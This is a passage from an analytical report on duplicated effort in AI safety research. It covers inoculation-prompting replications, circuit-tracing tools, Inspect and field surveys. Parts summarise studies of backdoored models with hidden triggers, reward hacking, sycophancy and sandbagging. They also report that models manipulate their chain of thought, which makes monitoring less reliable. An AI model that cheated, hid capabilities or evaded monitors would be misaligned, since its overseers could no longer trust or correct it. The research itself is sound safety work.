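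The shared name has been useful because later papers usually cite both groups, and anyone who searches for one will probably find the other. The joint release also meant that neither group could scoop the other. That mattered most to Wichers and Aram Ebtekar, who were listed first on their paper. They were on a fellowship and stood to lose more than the senior researchers advising them.

Neither the footnote nor the acknowledgements in the papers record how the groups found out about each other's work. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, the last author of the other paper, for feedback, but that feedback could have come before or after the discovery.

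The two groups had a likely connection in Azarbal, who advised Wichers's project along with Gillioz. The project's maths test adapts a dataset that Azarbal's group had published in July 2025, and Tan and colleagues cite three pieces of Azarbal's work from that year. If Tan's group had described its idea to Azarbal, or posted a paragraph about it, Wichers would probably have heard of it. Wichers's group also had a natural time to post a public note, after three of Wichers's co-authors had built a proof of concept. The note would have revealed little more than the idea.

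An earlier warning might not have saved much work, because the groups had divided the topic quite well by accident. But it could have improved the work, because their results conflicted on one practical question and they noticed only when they compared them in the comments under the announcement.

### Whether it works when only half the data is bad

Real training data is rarely all bad. If a developer can't tell which examples are bad, the simplest option is to add the same instruction to all of them. The two groups disagreed about whether this would work.

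Tan's evidence came from a test with a hidden trigger. The training set had 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A model trained on this data gives misaligned answers when it sees the string. Adding the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction to every example did much less to prevent this than an instruction to be malicious only when the request contained an unusual, unspecified token. Tan concluded in the comments that an instruction has to be consistent with all the data, and expected even slightly mixed datasets to cause trouble. *Inoculation follow-up work*, a document of ideas that Tan linked there, makes the same prediction.

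Wichers replied with a different result. In a dataset of half correct code and half cheating code, adding an instruction to cheat to every example had worked well with all three instructions tested on Qwen 2, and had also worked with the one tested on Mixtral. Wichers suggested follow-up experiments to find out why the results conflicted.

The two tests use different data as well as different models. In Tan's data, the trigger marks exactly which examples are bad, so the model can learn to misbehave only when the trigger appears. A general instruction to be evil doesn't explain that pattern. In Wichers's data, nothing marks the bad half. Wichers and colleagues' formula also predicts success in this case. With *H* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.8, the change is negative, so training should make the model cheat less. The formula cannot be the full explanation, since the instructions had not made Qwen 2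 cheat in the first place.

An April 2026 post, *Research note on selective inoculation*, came closest to testing the disputed case. The researchers built six datasets in which every answer had a wanted trait (capital letters or cited sources) and half the answers also had an unwanted one (evil, made-up facts or flattery). They compared adding a general instruction to every example with adding it only to examples that had the unwanted trait. Both methods suppressed the unwanted trait about equally well. The model kept more of the capital letters when only the examples with the unwanted trait had the instruction, but the methods differed little for cited sources. Each result comes from a single training run, and made-up facts remained common in the datasets with cited sources, perhaps because the model that added the sources had invented some of them.

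*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up study that began as a SPAR project. The team included people from both original papers, Tan and Gillioz. They tested six pairs of traits on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In most tests, only 5% of the distinct examples were clean. The team repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of what the model saw in training, and gave them a variety of ordinary prompts. All the other examples had the inoculation instruction.

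They then deliberately missorted some answers. Putting clean answers under the inoculation instruction barely changed how often the unwanted trait appeared in ordinary use, but putting bad answers under ordinary prompts made it appear substantially more often. A developer who is unsure whether an answer is bad should therefore add the instruction.

Wichers was right that adding one instruction to every example can work on mixed data in which nothing marks the bad examples, although it may weaken a trait the developer wants to keep. Tan's result for data with a hidden trigger still stands, and neither later study retested it. Tan was also right that sorting the data helps. On average, Dymkiewicz and colleagues got better results when they gave the clean examples an ordinary prompt than when they added the instruction to every example.

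If the sorting is accurate, the proportion of bad data may hardly matter for ordinary use. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes 17 training sets of 970 examples each. The share of bad examples ranged from none to all, and only the bad ones had the instruction. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate of misaligned answers in each run was between 3.2% and 5.9%.

### What other repeats found

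The basic effect has held up in several later tests. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3% in three models, two of which had already received special training to improve their alignment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained by reinforcement learning cheated nearly all the time with the instruction and almost never without it.

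By then Anthropic was already using the technique. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for real products. Anthropic also used it on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The same paper cites a 2026 study in which the technique only partly protected against cheating in reinforcement learning.

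Other repeats found weaknesses. The broadest was *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, published in February 2026 by Riché and Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors. They rebuilt four experiments from their own group's paper and three from the other group's. In several, an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey or Venus, also reduced the unwanted trait, sometimes as much as a real inoculation instruction did. The model had partly learned to show what it had picked up in training, good or bad, only when it saw the training prompt. A *k* below 1 produces this effect in Wichers and colleagues' formula.

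Riché and Warncke replaced the single instruction with thousands of rewordings. The wanted trait usually came back, but the unwanted one often did too. They concluded that the original results pointed in the right direction and that part of the measured effect came from the change of prompt. The size of that part depends on the experiment. Their estimates are rough because they used weaker models and a single run for each data point.

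Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models could still become misaligned when a harmless prompt had a similar form to the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. The team, which again included Tan, also returned to the educational version of the insecure-code data and found that GPT-4.1 trained on it became misaligned if the test question mentioned an educational purpose. The original test had not mentioned one, so the clue that both groups had cited was partly wrong. Tan and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that some system prompts could still bring out the bad behaviour. They changed "suppress" to "reduce" in the title of *Inoculation Prompting* when it appeared at a conference in 2026.

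The result from one of Wichers and colleagues' four settings also looks weaker now. They had counted how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, but a model can stop agreeing without learning to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the test that also checks whether the model corrects the user, which it rarely did.

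### Whether independent repeats are worth paying for

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes standards that funders, journals and labs could apply to safety research. One is independent verification, including adversarial tests in which other teams try to make a result fail. Navaie argues that alignment needs stricter checks than most AI research because a rare failure could be catastrophic and an advanced model might hide its faults during testing.

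In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also strict, since the first paper to report a result usually can't cite later replications. Tan's and Wichers's groups could cite each other only because they had coordinated their release.

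Their accidental repeat was worthwhile. It showed within a day of publication that the technique worked on a large commercial model and on several small public ones, for quite different behaviours. It also exposed the disagreement over mixed data, which neither paper would have revealed alone. The repeat took little compute, since Wichers and colleagues' coding runs lasted only about 50 to 200 training steps.

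But the two original groups, who had accidentally repeated each other's work, both missed the problem that Riché and Warncke found. Both had tried irrelevant instructions and concluded that these did little. Two teams working on a new idea at the same time tend to try the same obvious controls, so their agreement is weak evidence against problems that those controls miss. Riché and Warncke suspected a particular flaw and designed their experiments to look for it. A funder would probably learn more from paying a second team to look for flaws in a published result than from paying two teams to develop the same idea.

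Repeating an experiment this way takes a lot of skilled time. Riché and Warncke could not properly reproduce the coding experiment, even though Wichers and colleagues had released their code. In the Reddit experiment, training made their model less persuasive, whereas it had made Wichers and colleagues' model slightly more persuasive. Riché and Warncke blamed small differences in how the two groups had prompted the models. Without such detailed work, it is hard to tell whether the original result was false or the experiment was badly copied.

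It is less clear who should do the checking. The papers by Riché and Warncke, Dubiński and colleagues, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues each had at least one author from the original papers. Those authors knew where the weak points were likely to be, and they published results that made their own technique look worse. Other researchers might be less willing to do that, which is the best reason to pay outsiders to check as well.

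Published checks can also prevent duplication. In February 2026, a fellow at ERA, an AI safety fellowship, posted *Inoculation Prompting: Open Questions and My Research Priorities*, partly to help others avoid repeating the work. The fellow had planned to study whether the technique merely hides bad behaviour behind a particular prompt, but lowered that question's priority after Riché and Warncke partly answered it.

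Funders have the strongest reason to pay when a result is cheap to test and developers already rely on it. Inoculation prompting met both conditions within months. A funder could reasonably wait if no developer uses the technique.

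## Circuit tracing: shared tools and a divided workload

In March 2025 Anthropic published a way of tracing how a language model arrives at its next word. The method needs a lot of code and some expensive trained networks, so a group with only the paper would have had to rebuild both. Two months later Anthropic released software for the method and helped other groups get started. By August, researchers from five organisations had written a joint report on what they had found with it.

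### How an attribution graph works

Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model should answer "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned only to associate Dallas with Austin. An attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features led to an answer and how strongly, can help show which of these happened.

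The method relies on transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input, using only a few active features, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder and follow the computation from one interpretable feature to the next.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and every later one. If *a*<sub>*k*</sub> is the list of feature strengths in layer *k*, and *W*<sub>*k*→*n*</sub> holds the weights with which those features write to layer *n*, the predicted output of layer *n* is

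*ŷ*<sub>*n*</sub> = *W*<sub>1→*n*</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2→*n*</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *W*<sub>*n*→*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*</sub>

Training brings these predictions close to the real outputs while penalising active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it weakens strong features less than the L1 penalty does.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". In an 18-layer test model, its most likely next word matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers therefore add an error term to each of the transcoder's predictions, which makes the two models' outputs identical. They also hold constant the model's attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Each feature's input is then a sum in which an earlier feature with strength *a* and connection weight *w* contributes *a*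 × *w*.

Each arrow in the graph is a contribution to a feature. In a made-up example, a "Dallas" feature with strength 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature contributes 0.5, and an error term contributes 0.4. The Texas feature receives 2.4 in total, of which 0.4 is unexplained.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows between its nodes. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning method typically removes about nine in ten nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Someone then has to label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them most.

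The finished graph is still a hypothesis, because the replacement model may compute the answer differently from the original model. Researchers test it by changing features and watching the output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) did this in *circuit-tracer* with Gemma 2 2B, a small public model from Google. They multiplied the strength of the Texas features by −4. They also took California features from a similar prompt about Oakland and raised them to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as a step toward naming the capital.

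### Why rebuilding it is expensive

Most of the compute goes into training the transcoders. In a 16-layer model, cross-layer transcoders need 16 sets of output weights for the first layer's features, 15 for the second layer's, and so on, or 136 in total. Per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, need 16.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in *CLT-Forge*, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The model's activations are 2,048 numbers wide, so the transcoder's output weights alone come to 136 × 65,536 × 2,048, or about 18 billion numbers, while the model has a little over one billion. Training the transcoder took 17 hours on eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip.

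The training data also takes up a lot of space. For each word fragment, the transcoder needs the input and output of all 16 MLPs, each of which is 2,048 numbers long. At two bytes per number, that is 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes. A billion fragments need about 131 terabytes, consistent with the "more than 130 terabytes" given in the joint report, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Draye and colleagues used 300 million fragments and compressed their data from about 20 terabytes to 4.

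A group working from the paper alone would also have to find good settings by trial and error. For example, the sparsity penalty and the learning rate affect each other, and a bad combination leaves many features that never activate. The group would then still need software to compute the graphs, display them and run the tests.

### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's March paper came with training advice, a description of the pruning method and code for displaying graphs. On 29 May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that computes graphs for public models and lets users test them. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia, its website for exploring the features of public models, so people could make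 graphs without writing code.

The library does not train transcoders. For the first Gemma graphs, the Fellows used ones that Google DeepMind had published in 2024 as part of Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 2. Anyone studying that model could therefore start without training transcoders first.

Anthropic's researchers also spent significant time helping outside organisations, including Neuronpedia, to understand the method and implement it properly, according to *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). Johnny Lin founded Neuronpedia, so this is a first-hand account from someone who benefited.

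These releases did not prevent all the rebuilding. At about the same time, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, wrote its own graph library called Attribute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote another for internal use and trained its own transcoders, as described in its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Both groups deliberately replicated Anthropic's work, but all three still wrote much the same software.

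### The August 2025 report

The joint report has 18 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. Hanna, Ameisen and Owen Lewis wrote the part on replications. Piotrowski and four others wrote the comparison of transcoders. Lindsey and Neel Nanda wrote the list of open problems. EleutherAI contributed a training library for groups with few chips, and Google DeepMind described how it sped up its own training code. The Fellows extended circuit-tracer to support cross-layer transcoders and released trained ones for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

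The replications broadly agreed with Anthropic's original work. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma 2 2B activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", although some paths also led straight from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found one feature that activates only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11 and favours larger numbers. Another feature favoured even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study of the same behaviour, using a different method, had described the mechanism somewhat differently. The groups used small models, so the mechanisms they found were often less interesting than those Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

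The main new work was a comparison of transcoders. The researchers trained many versions on GPT-2, each with 100 million tokens, and scored them on the same 260 prompts. They used the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt rather than from error terms.

| Change | Intended benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer instead of per-layer features | Simpler, more complete graphs | Better for the same number of parameters, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse |
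| A "skip connection", an extra direct path from the MLP's input to its output | Much of the cross-layer benefit at a lower cost | Smaller prediction errors, but generally lower replacement scores on GPT-2; some advantage on Llama |
| Sharing output weights between features in different layers | Less memory and computation | About as good as per-layer transcoders; better with a skip connection |
| Further training to match the original model's predictions | Errors that matter less | Predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705 |

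Several of these ideas had looked promising, so publishing the failures probably saved other groups from trying them. EleutherAI also found that training without shuffling the data made little difference to the final result, so a small group could avoid storing 130 terabytes. It timed several routines for the multiplication that takes up much of the computation, and the slowest took 8.35 seconds while the fastest took 0.84.

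### Whether sharing saved work

Lin wrote that the collaboration helped the organisations avoid duplicating effort, because four teams had divided up the work on eleven types of transcoder. This is plausible, but Lin was a participant, and nobody knows what the four teams would have done separately. The report credits authors by section, so readers cannot tell which team trained which transcoder. The shared test prompts suggest that the teams coordinated, since separate projects would be unlikely to choose the same ones.

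Draye and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, provide some outside evidence. They used circuit-tracer to compute graphs rather than write a replacement, but they wrote their own training code because Anthropic had not released its code. They mention four earlier public libraries that can train cross-layer transcoders, none of which did everything they wanted. That makes at least five public training libraries, while Hanna and colleagues mention only one public alternative to their own graph software. The comparison is rough because training has to suit each group's hardware, but people did mostly rebuild the part that Anthropic had kept private.

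Other researchers use the graphs as a starting point. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to automatically group and label features in graphs from existing tools. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing as one step in a method for finding written reasoning that does not match what the model computed.

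Sharing trained transcoders can save even more work than sharing code. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) announced sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. To make them, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, more than 800 times the 130 terabytes in the Llama example, and trained over a trillion parameters. Very few outside groups have the resources to repeat that. Hanna and other contributors made circuit-tracer work with the new transcoders within three weeks.

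Some groups still train their own transcoders. Draye and colleagues did so for Llama 3.2 1B, which already had public cross-layer transcoders, but their aim was to test a training library. In February 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* described new transcoders for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Gemma Scope 2 already covered. That team probably started before Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, and may have needed features for images as well as text.

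A results site saves work differently, by letting people look up what others have done. Users had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, and by November 2026 the site offered a search over 50 million features. Each feature has its own page, and users can save and share graphs. But a saved graph isn't necessarily a finding, and people may have made many of the 7,000 just to try out the tool.

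### Inspect, a shared framework for testing models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had a similar experience with Inspect, its software for testing what AI models can do. A serious test may need to give a model tools, run its code in a secure environment, score the answers and keep a record. AISI made Inspect public in May 2024 so other groups would not have to build all this themselves.

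The best evidence that Inspect saved work is that Apollo Research, a safety group that tests models, replaced its own framework with it. According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026), Apollo switched after a three-month trial and said some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. AISI has an interest in promoting Inspect, but Apollo is unlikely to have abandoned working software without a good reason. METR, another testing group, has built its own platform on top of Inspect. AISI reported in late 2024 that more than 50 people had contributed code, and by June 2026 more than 240 had.

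Inspect Evals, a companion project, collects ready-made tests. It had more than 90 in September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, based its version of one cybersecurity test on the shared copy. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from the group that maintains the collection, described users who ran their own checks because they did not trust the tests. Some tests crashed, and others gave wrong results without warning. These organisations did not have to write the tests, but each repeated the work of checking them. The maintainers could have prevented some of this repetition by checking the tests better, but they did not have enough staff.

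### Problems with shared tools

A bug in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. In January 2026, the release notes for Decode Research's *circuit-tracer* reported that the software had been leaving out the skip connection when it calculated error terms for transcoders that have one. As a result, some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 overstated the errors. Gemma 3 support was only six days old, but the Llama graphs may have been wrong for longer.

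The mistake might also affect the joint report's finding that skip connections reduced prediction errors without improving the replacement score. Larger error terms lower that score. The report suggested that the connections might be passing on errors from earlier layers. The release notes do not mention the comparison, which may have used different code, but it would be worth running again.

Separate implementations help catch such mistakes. Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) describes new software for running models and reading their activations. Neuronpedia's developers compared its output with that of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in those tools. So the work on EleutherAI's and Goodfire's separate versions of circuit tracing was not necessarily wasted, although the versions would be most useful if someone compared all three on the same prompts.

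Comparing code does not catch flaws in the method itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose true computation the researchers knew. The model reached its answer in several steps, but a cross-layer transcoder could represent this computation as several one-step paths with the same output. In the Dallas example, this would mean a direct path from Dallas to Austin with no Texas feature. The one-step version has fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The researchers found preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

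This bias does not undermine the Texas finding, because it would hide an intermediate step, and changing the Texas features did change the answer. But it is a reason to doubt direct paths in graphs made with cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues describe another fault in the method. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show features that work like entries in a lookup table. Repeating the analysis with new transcoders would probably show the lookup table again.

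Shared tools also make some questions much easier to study than others. Circuit-tracer works best on a short prompt and a single next word, in a small model for which someone has already trained transcoders. Because it holds attention fixed, its graphs cannot show why a model attended to one word rather than another. When a tool makes a topic easier to study, it can also lead several groups to choose that topic. Hanna and colleagues suggested using circuits to study unfaithful reasoning, and the 2026 paper on detecting it did so. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) had already used attribution graphs to look for faulty reasoning steps. The two questions differ, but they are close enough that the groups would have benefited from knowing about each other early.

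These tools also depend on a few people. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), Neuronpedia thanked four people for the behind-the-scenes work that makes the site possible. In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact asked for the equivalent of three full-time staff for Inspect Evals, which two governments' testing teams use, but its contract with AISI paid for only 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it considered the bare minimum. Donors, including Nanda, then provided $50,000 to cover the gap, and Nanda agreed with another donor that a larger funder should take over in the long run.

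Open code reduces this risk because someone else can take over maintaining the tools. Lin published Neuronpedia's code and four terabytes of data in March 2025 (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin, 2025). Decode Research has since taken over circuit-tracer from Anthropic's Fellows. But a new maintainer would still have to pay for the servers, and Neuronpedia's current funders include Anthropic, whose methods it hosts.

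### The tools in 2026

Outside contributors have since removed some of circuit-tracer's limits. One added a way to trace quantities other than the next word, which the joint report had listed as an open problem. Zheng Zhao helped make transcoders from a team at Meta work with the library. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia now offers its graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

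Since May 2026, posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, have mostly covered newer tools, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into text, and its Jacobian lens, another way to study what a model represents. The website can host new methods as they arrive, but a transcoder is of little use for any model except the one it imitates, so when researchers move to a new model, someone has to pay to train new transcoders.

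AI has made the code itself much cheaper. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) says that building an interpretability tool often takes only a few dollars and a good prompt. These tools are hard to find, so in April the Neuronpedia team launched Interpretability Explorer, a public map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. If code stays this cheap, shared libraries will save less work than they did in 2025, but shared transcoders will still save a lot of computing power because they are already trained. The map will help only if researchers check it before they build, and they have less reason to check when they can build a tool in an afternoon.

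## Published agendas and yearly surveys of the field

Before starting a project, a researcher can read what other groups have published about their plans. Some groups publish a research agenda, which sets out the questions they plan to work on. Others publish lists of open problems they hope somebody will solve. Surveys describe who has been working on what. People often call all of these agendas, although they are useful for different things. For example, a researcher can learn from a list of open problems why a question matters without learning that four teams have already started on it.

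### How the shallow reviews are made

The fullest survey is the yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety. Gavin compiled the first in 2023 because older maps of the field were out of date and researchers had no shared knowledge of what others were working on, had abandoned or had renamed. Gavin intended it partly for readers who had just seen a surprising result and wondered who else was working on it. The review included any line of work that Gavin had heard of and that at least one person had recently pursued.

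Arb Research was more methodical in making the 2025 edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team searched for preprints that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They also went through the Alignment Forum, conference pages and a year of Twitter, collecting more than 3,000 links in all. A language model discarded the irrelevant links and sorted the rest by topic, but it missed things systematically, so the team went through the links again by hand. Ten friends reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the team then asked 50 specialists to check their own areas.

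Arb Research's yearly survey has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb attributes the increase partly to growth in the field and partly to a more thorough search. The team spent about two hours on each of roughly 70 agendas, or around ten minutes per link. That is enough time to find out what a paper is about, but often too little to tell whether two papers report the same experiment.

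The review leaves out private documents and misses some public work. The team tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but says it mostly failed and captured the kind of work people can already write papers about. It also warns that an omission is not strong evidence against a paper's or researcher's relevance. If someone checks an idea against the review and finds nothing, that is only a weak sign that nobody is working on it.

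The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so a reader in December 2026 is missing a full year of work. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year and expects that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop making sense.

### What an entry tells a reader

A typical entry describes the work and how it is supposed to make AI safer (its "theory of change"). It names some of the people involved and links to what they published that year. Many entries also list funders, published criticisms, and an estimate of how hard a version of the alignment problem the work is meant to handle.

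Entries vary widely in size. One in the 2023 edition covered a single researcher, Victor Levoso, who had $86,000 to find out whether a particular kind of Google model really learns by trial and error while it is running. Anyone planning the same study would have recognised the overlap at once. Another entry covered all ambitious work on mechanistic interpretability, with a guess of 80 full-time staff. It listed Chris Olah of Anthropic and Lee Sharkey, whose teams had both been working on sparse autoencoders, but a reader could not have told from those names which of the 80 people were running similar experiments. In 2025 the largest entry was for "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models by training on their outputs. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 staff worked on it and called it leaderless.

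The names listed don't always show whom to ask. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry on the review's website, covers the use of simple interpretability tools on practical safety problems. It lists Neel Nanda alongside the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A student with a half-finished experiment should probably write to Nanda, who does this kind of work.

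Inoculation prompting shows both the value and the limits of the reviews. The 2025 entry names Daniel Tan, from one of the two original groups, and Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, who advised the other. If such an entry had existed that spring, either group could have found the other in minutes. But the groups published in October, and Arb Research could hardly have listed a technique that nobody had yet described in public.

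Any yearly survey lags behind current research. If papers come out evenly through the year, the average paper comes out six months before the next edition, and work on it began months earlier. A 20-week project can therefore start and finish between editions. The reviews are much better at stopping people from repeating published work, including work that failed, because the editors also list inactive agendas. For unfinished projects, the reviews' main value is in showing readers whom to contact. Arb Research says one of its purposes is to help readers "find who to talk to for actual information".

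### OpenAI's missing agenda

The 2025 review lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" and notes that Boaz Barak, a researcher there, had offered personal views. OpenAI was still doing plenty of safety research at the time, and the same entry links to more than ten of its papers and posts.

What counts as an agenda is partly a matter of judgement. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international statement of research priorities, includes an OpenAI document among the earlier frameworks it draws on.

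OpenAI has since become more open about its alignment work. Its post *Hello World* introduces a research blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas that are too early or too narrow for a full paper. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, one of the company's researchers described finding more safety research at OpenAI than expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the main company blog and had no other place to be published. The new blog should reduce rediscovery by publishing results that would otherwise have stayed internal. *Hello World* does not list the questions OpenAI will work on next.

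The nearest thing to an agenda is *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published in September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to do what it is asked, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to good principles when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new. To check whether training has worked, OpenAI has relied mainly on monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI is therefore looking for ways to keep the reasoning readable, and for monitors that also use the model's internal activity.

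An outside researcher who wants to build a monitor of that kind now knows that OpenAI is working on one. The essay doesn't specify the model, the method or the test, so the researcher still can't tell whether the two projects would be the same. MATS's recruitment page, *OpenAI Safety Team*, is more specific. Its examples come from what OpenAI's mentors are actively working on, and one example is how a coding agent behaves after an automated overseer refuses it a permission.

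So "None" is only partly out of date. OpenAI has published its broad directions and some example projects, but they are scattered across an essay, a blog and a recruitment page. Even a full plan might not be a very reliable guide to what its researchers will work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to.

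### Lists of open problems

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed list of open problems for a single area. It covers problems with the methods, problems in applying them, and social and philosophical questions. Its nearly 30 authors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and smaller groups. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, paid for the work.

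The authors explain in detail why each problem matters. On sparse autoencoders, for example, they point out that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction built from 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite earlier attempts at many of the problems, which helps newcomers avoid repeating published work. In a footnote, they say that nobody had publicly applied the method to every part of a model. This suggests that the work had yet to be done, although a lab could have done it without publishing.

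A problem listed as open may already have someone working on it. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability," published in January 2025, says it is not straightforward to turn features spread over several layers into a causal account of how a model works. In March, Anthropic published its circuit-tracing method, which does much of this with cross-layer transcoders. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is an author of both papers. The method needs so much training that Anthropic's project must have been well under way when the list appeared. A student who picked the problem in February would have been competing with Lindsey.

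The problem was still open in January, and circuit tracing did not solve all of it, so this doesn't mean that anyone misled readers. But the people best qualified to list a field's open problems are usually working on some of them, and a sentence such as "two of us are trying this" would have been easy to add.

The Singapore Consensus covers far more topics in much less detail. For the 2025 edition, a committee drafted a list from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier documents. More than 100 people from 11 countries then discussed it at a meeting in April. The aim was to record points of broad agreement, so an item's inclusion is good evidence that many experts think it matters. Other groups are probably working on it too, because the same question had often appeared in several of the earlier documents.

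Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition after another meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They added a fourth main area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, and sorted the priorities by policy area. In one case, child safety and image-based abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature and suggest that the bottleneck is common standards and adoption rather than research. More advice of this kind would help readers choose a topic.

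Another of their priorities is to develop tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide what it can do (sandbagging). The executive summary and the list of priorities do not list who is working on this. Arb Research's 2025 entry on sandbagging lists six people, including Teun van der Weij and Cameron Tice, and gives Anthropic and the UK government as funders. Someone who reads both documents can see that the question matters and whom to ask about it.

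| Document | Shows that a question matters | Shows that someone is working on it |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research's 2025 review | Partly, through theories of change and criticisms | Names people and their published work, up to November 2025 |
| Sharkey and colleagues' open problems | Yes, with detailed reasons | Cites published attempts |
| The Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with wide agreement | Hardly at all |
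| Pachocki's essay | Yes, in OpenAI's view | Gives OpenAI's directions, without individual projects |

A list could also suggest who should work on each problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) does this for risk management, identifying the actors best placed to address each problem it describes. An alignment list could do the same, for example by marking the problems that require access to a lab's unreleased models, so that outsiders could leave those to the labs. This would divide the work between types of organisation, although two universities could still choose the same problem.

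### What funders know

A funder's call for proposals is stronger evidence that a question matters, because the funder is prepared to pay for an answer. Applicants still can't see who else is applying, but the funder sees all the proposals before most of the work has begun. In the earlier example of a 20-week project, a warning in week 4 saved a net 7.6 weeks. By the same formula, a warning before the project starts would save ten weeks.

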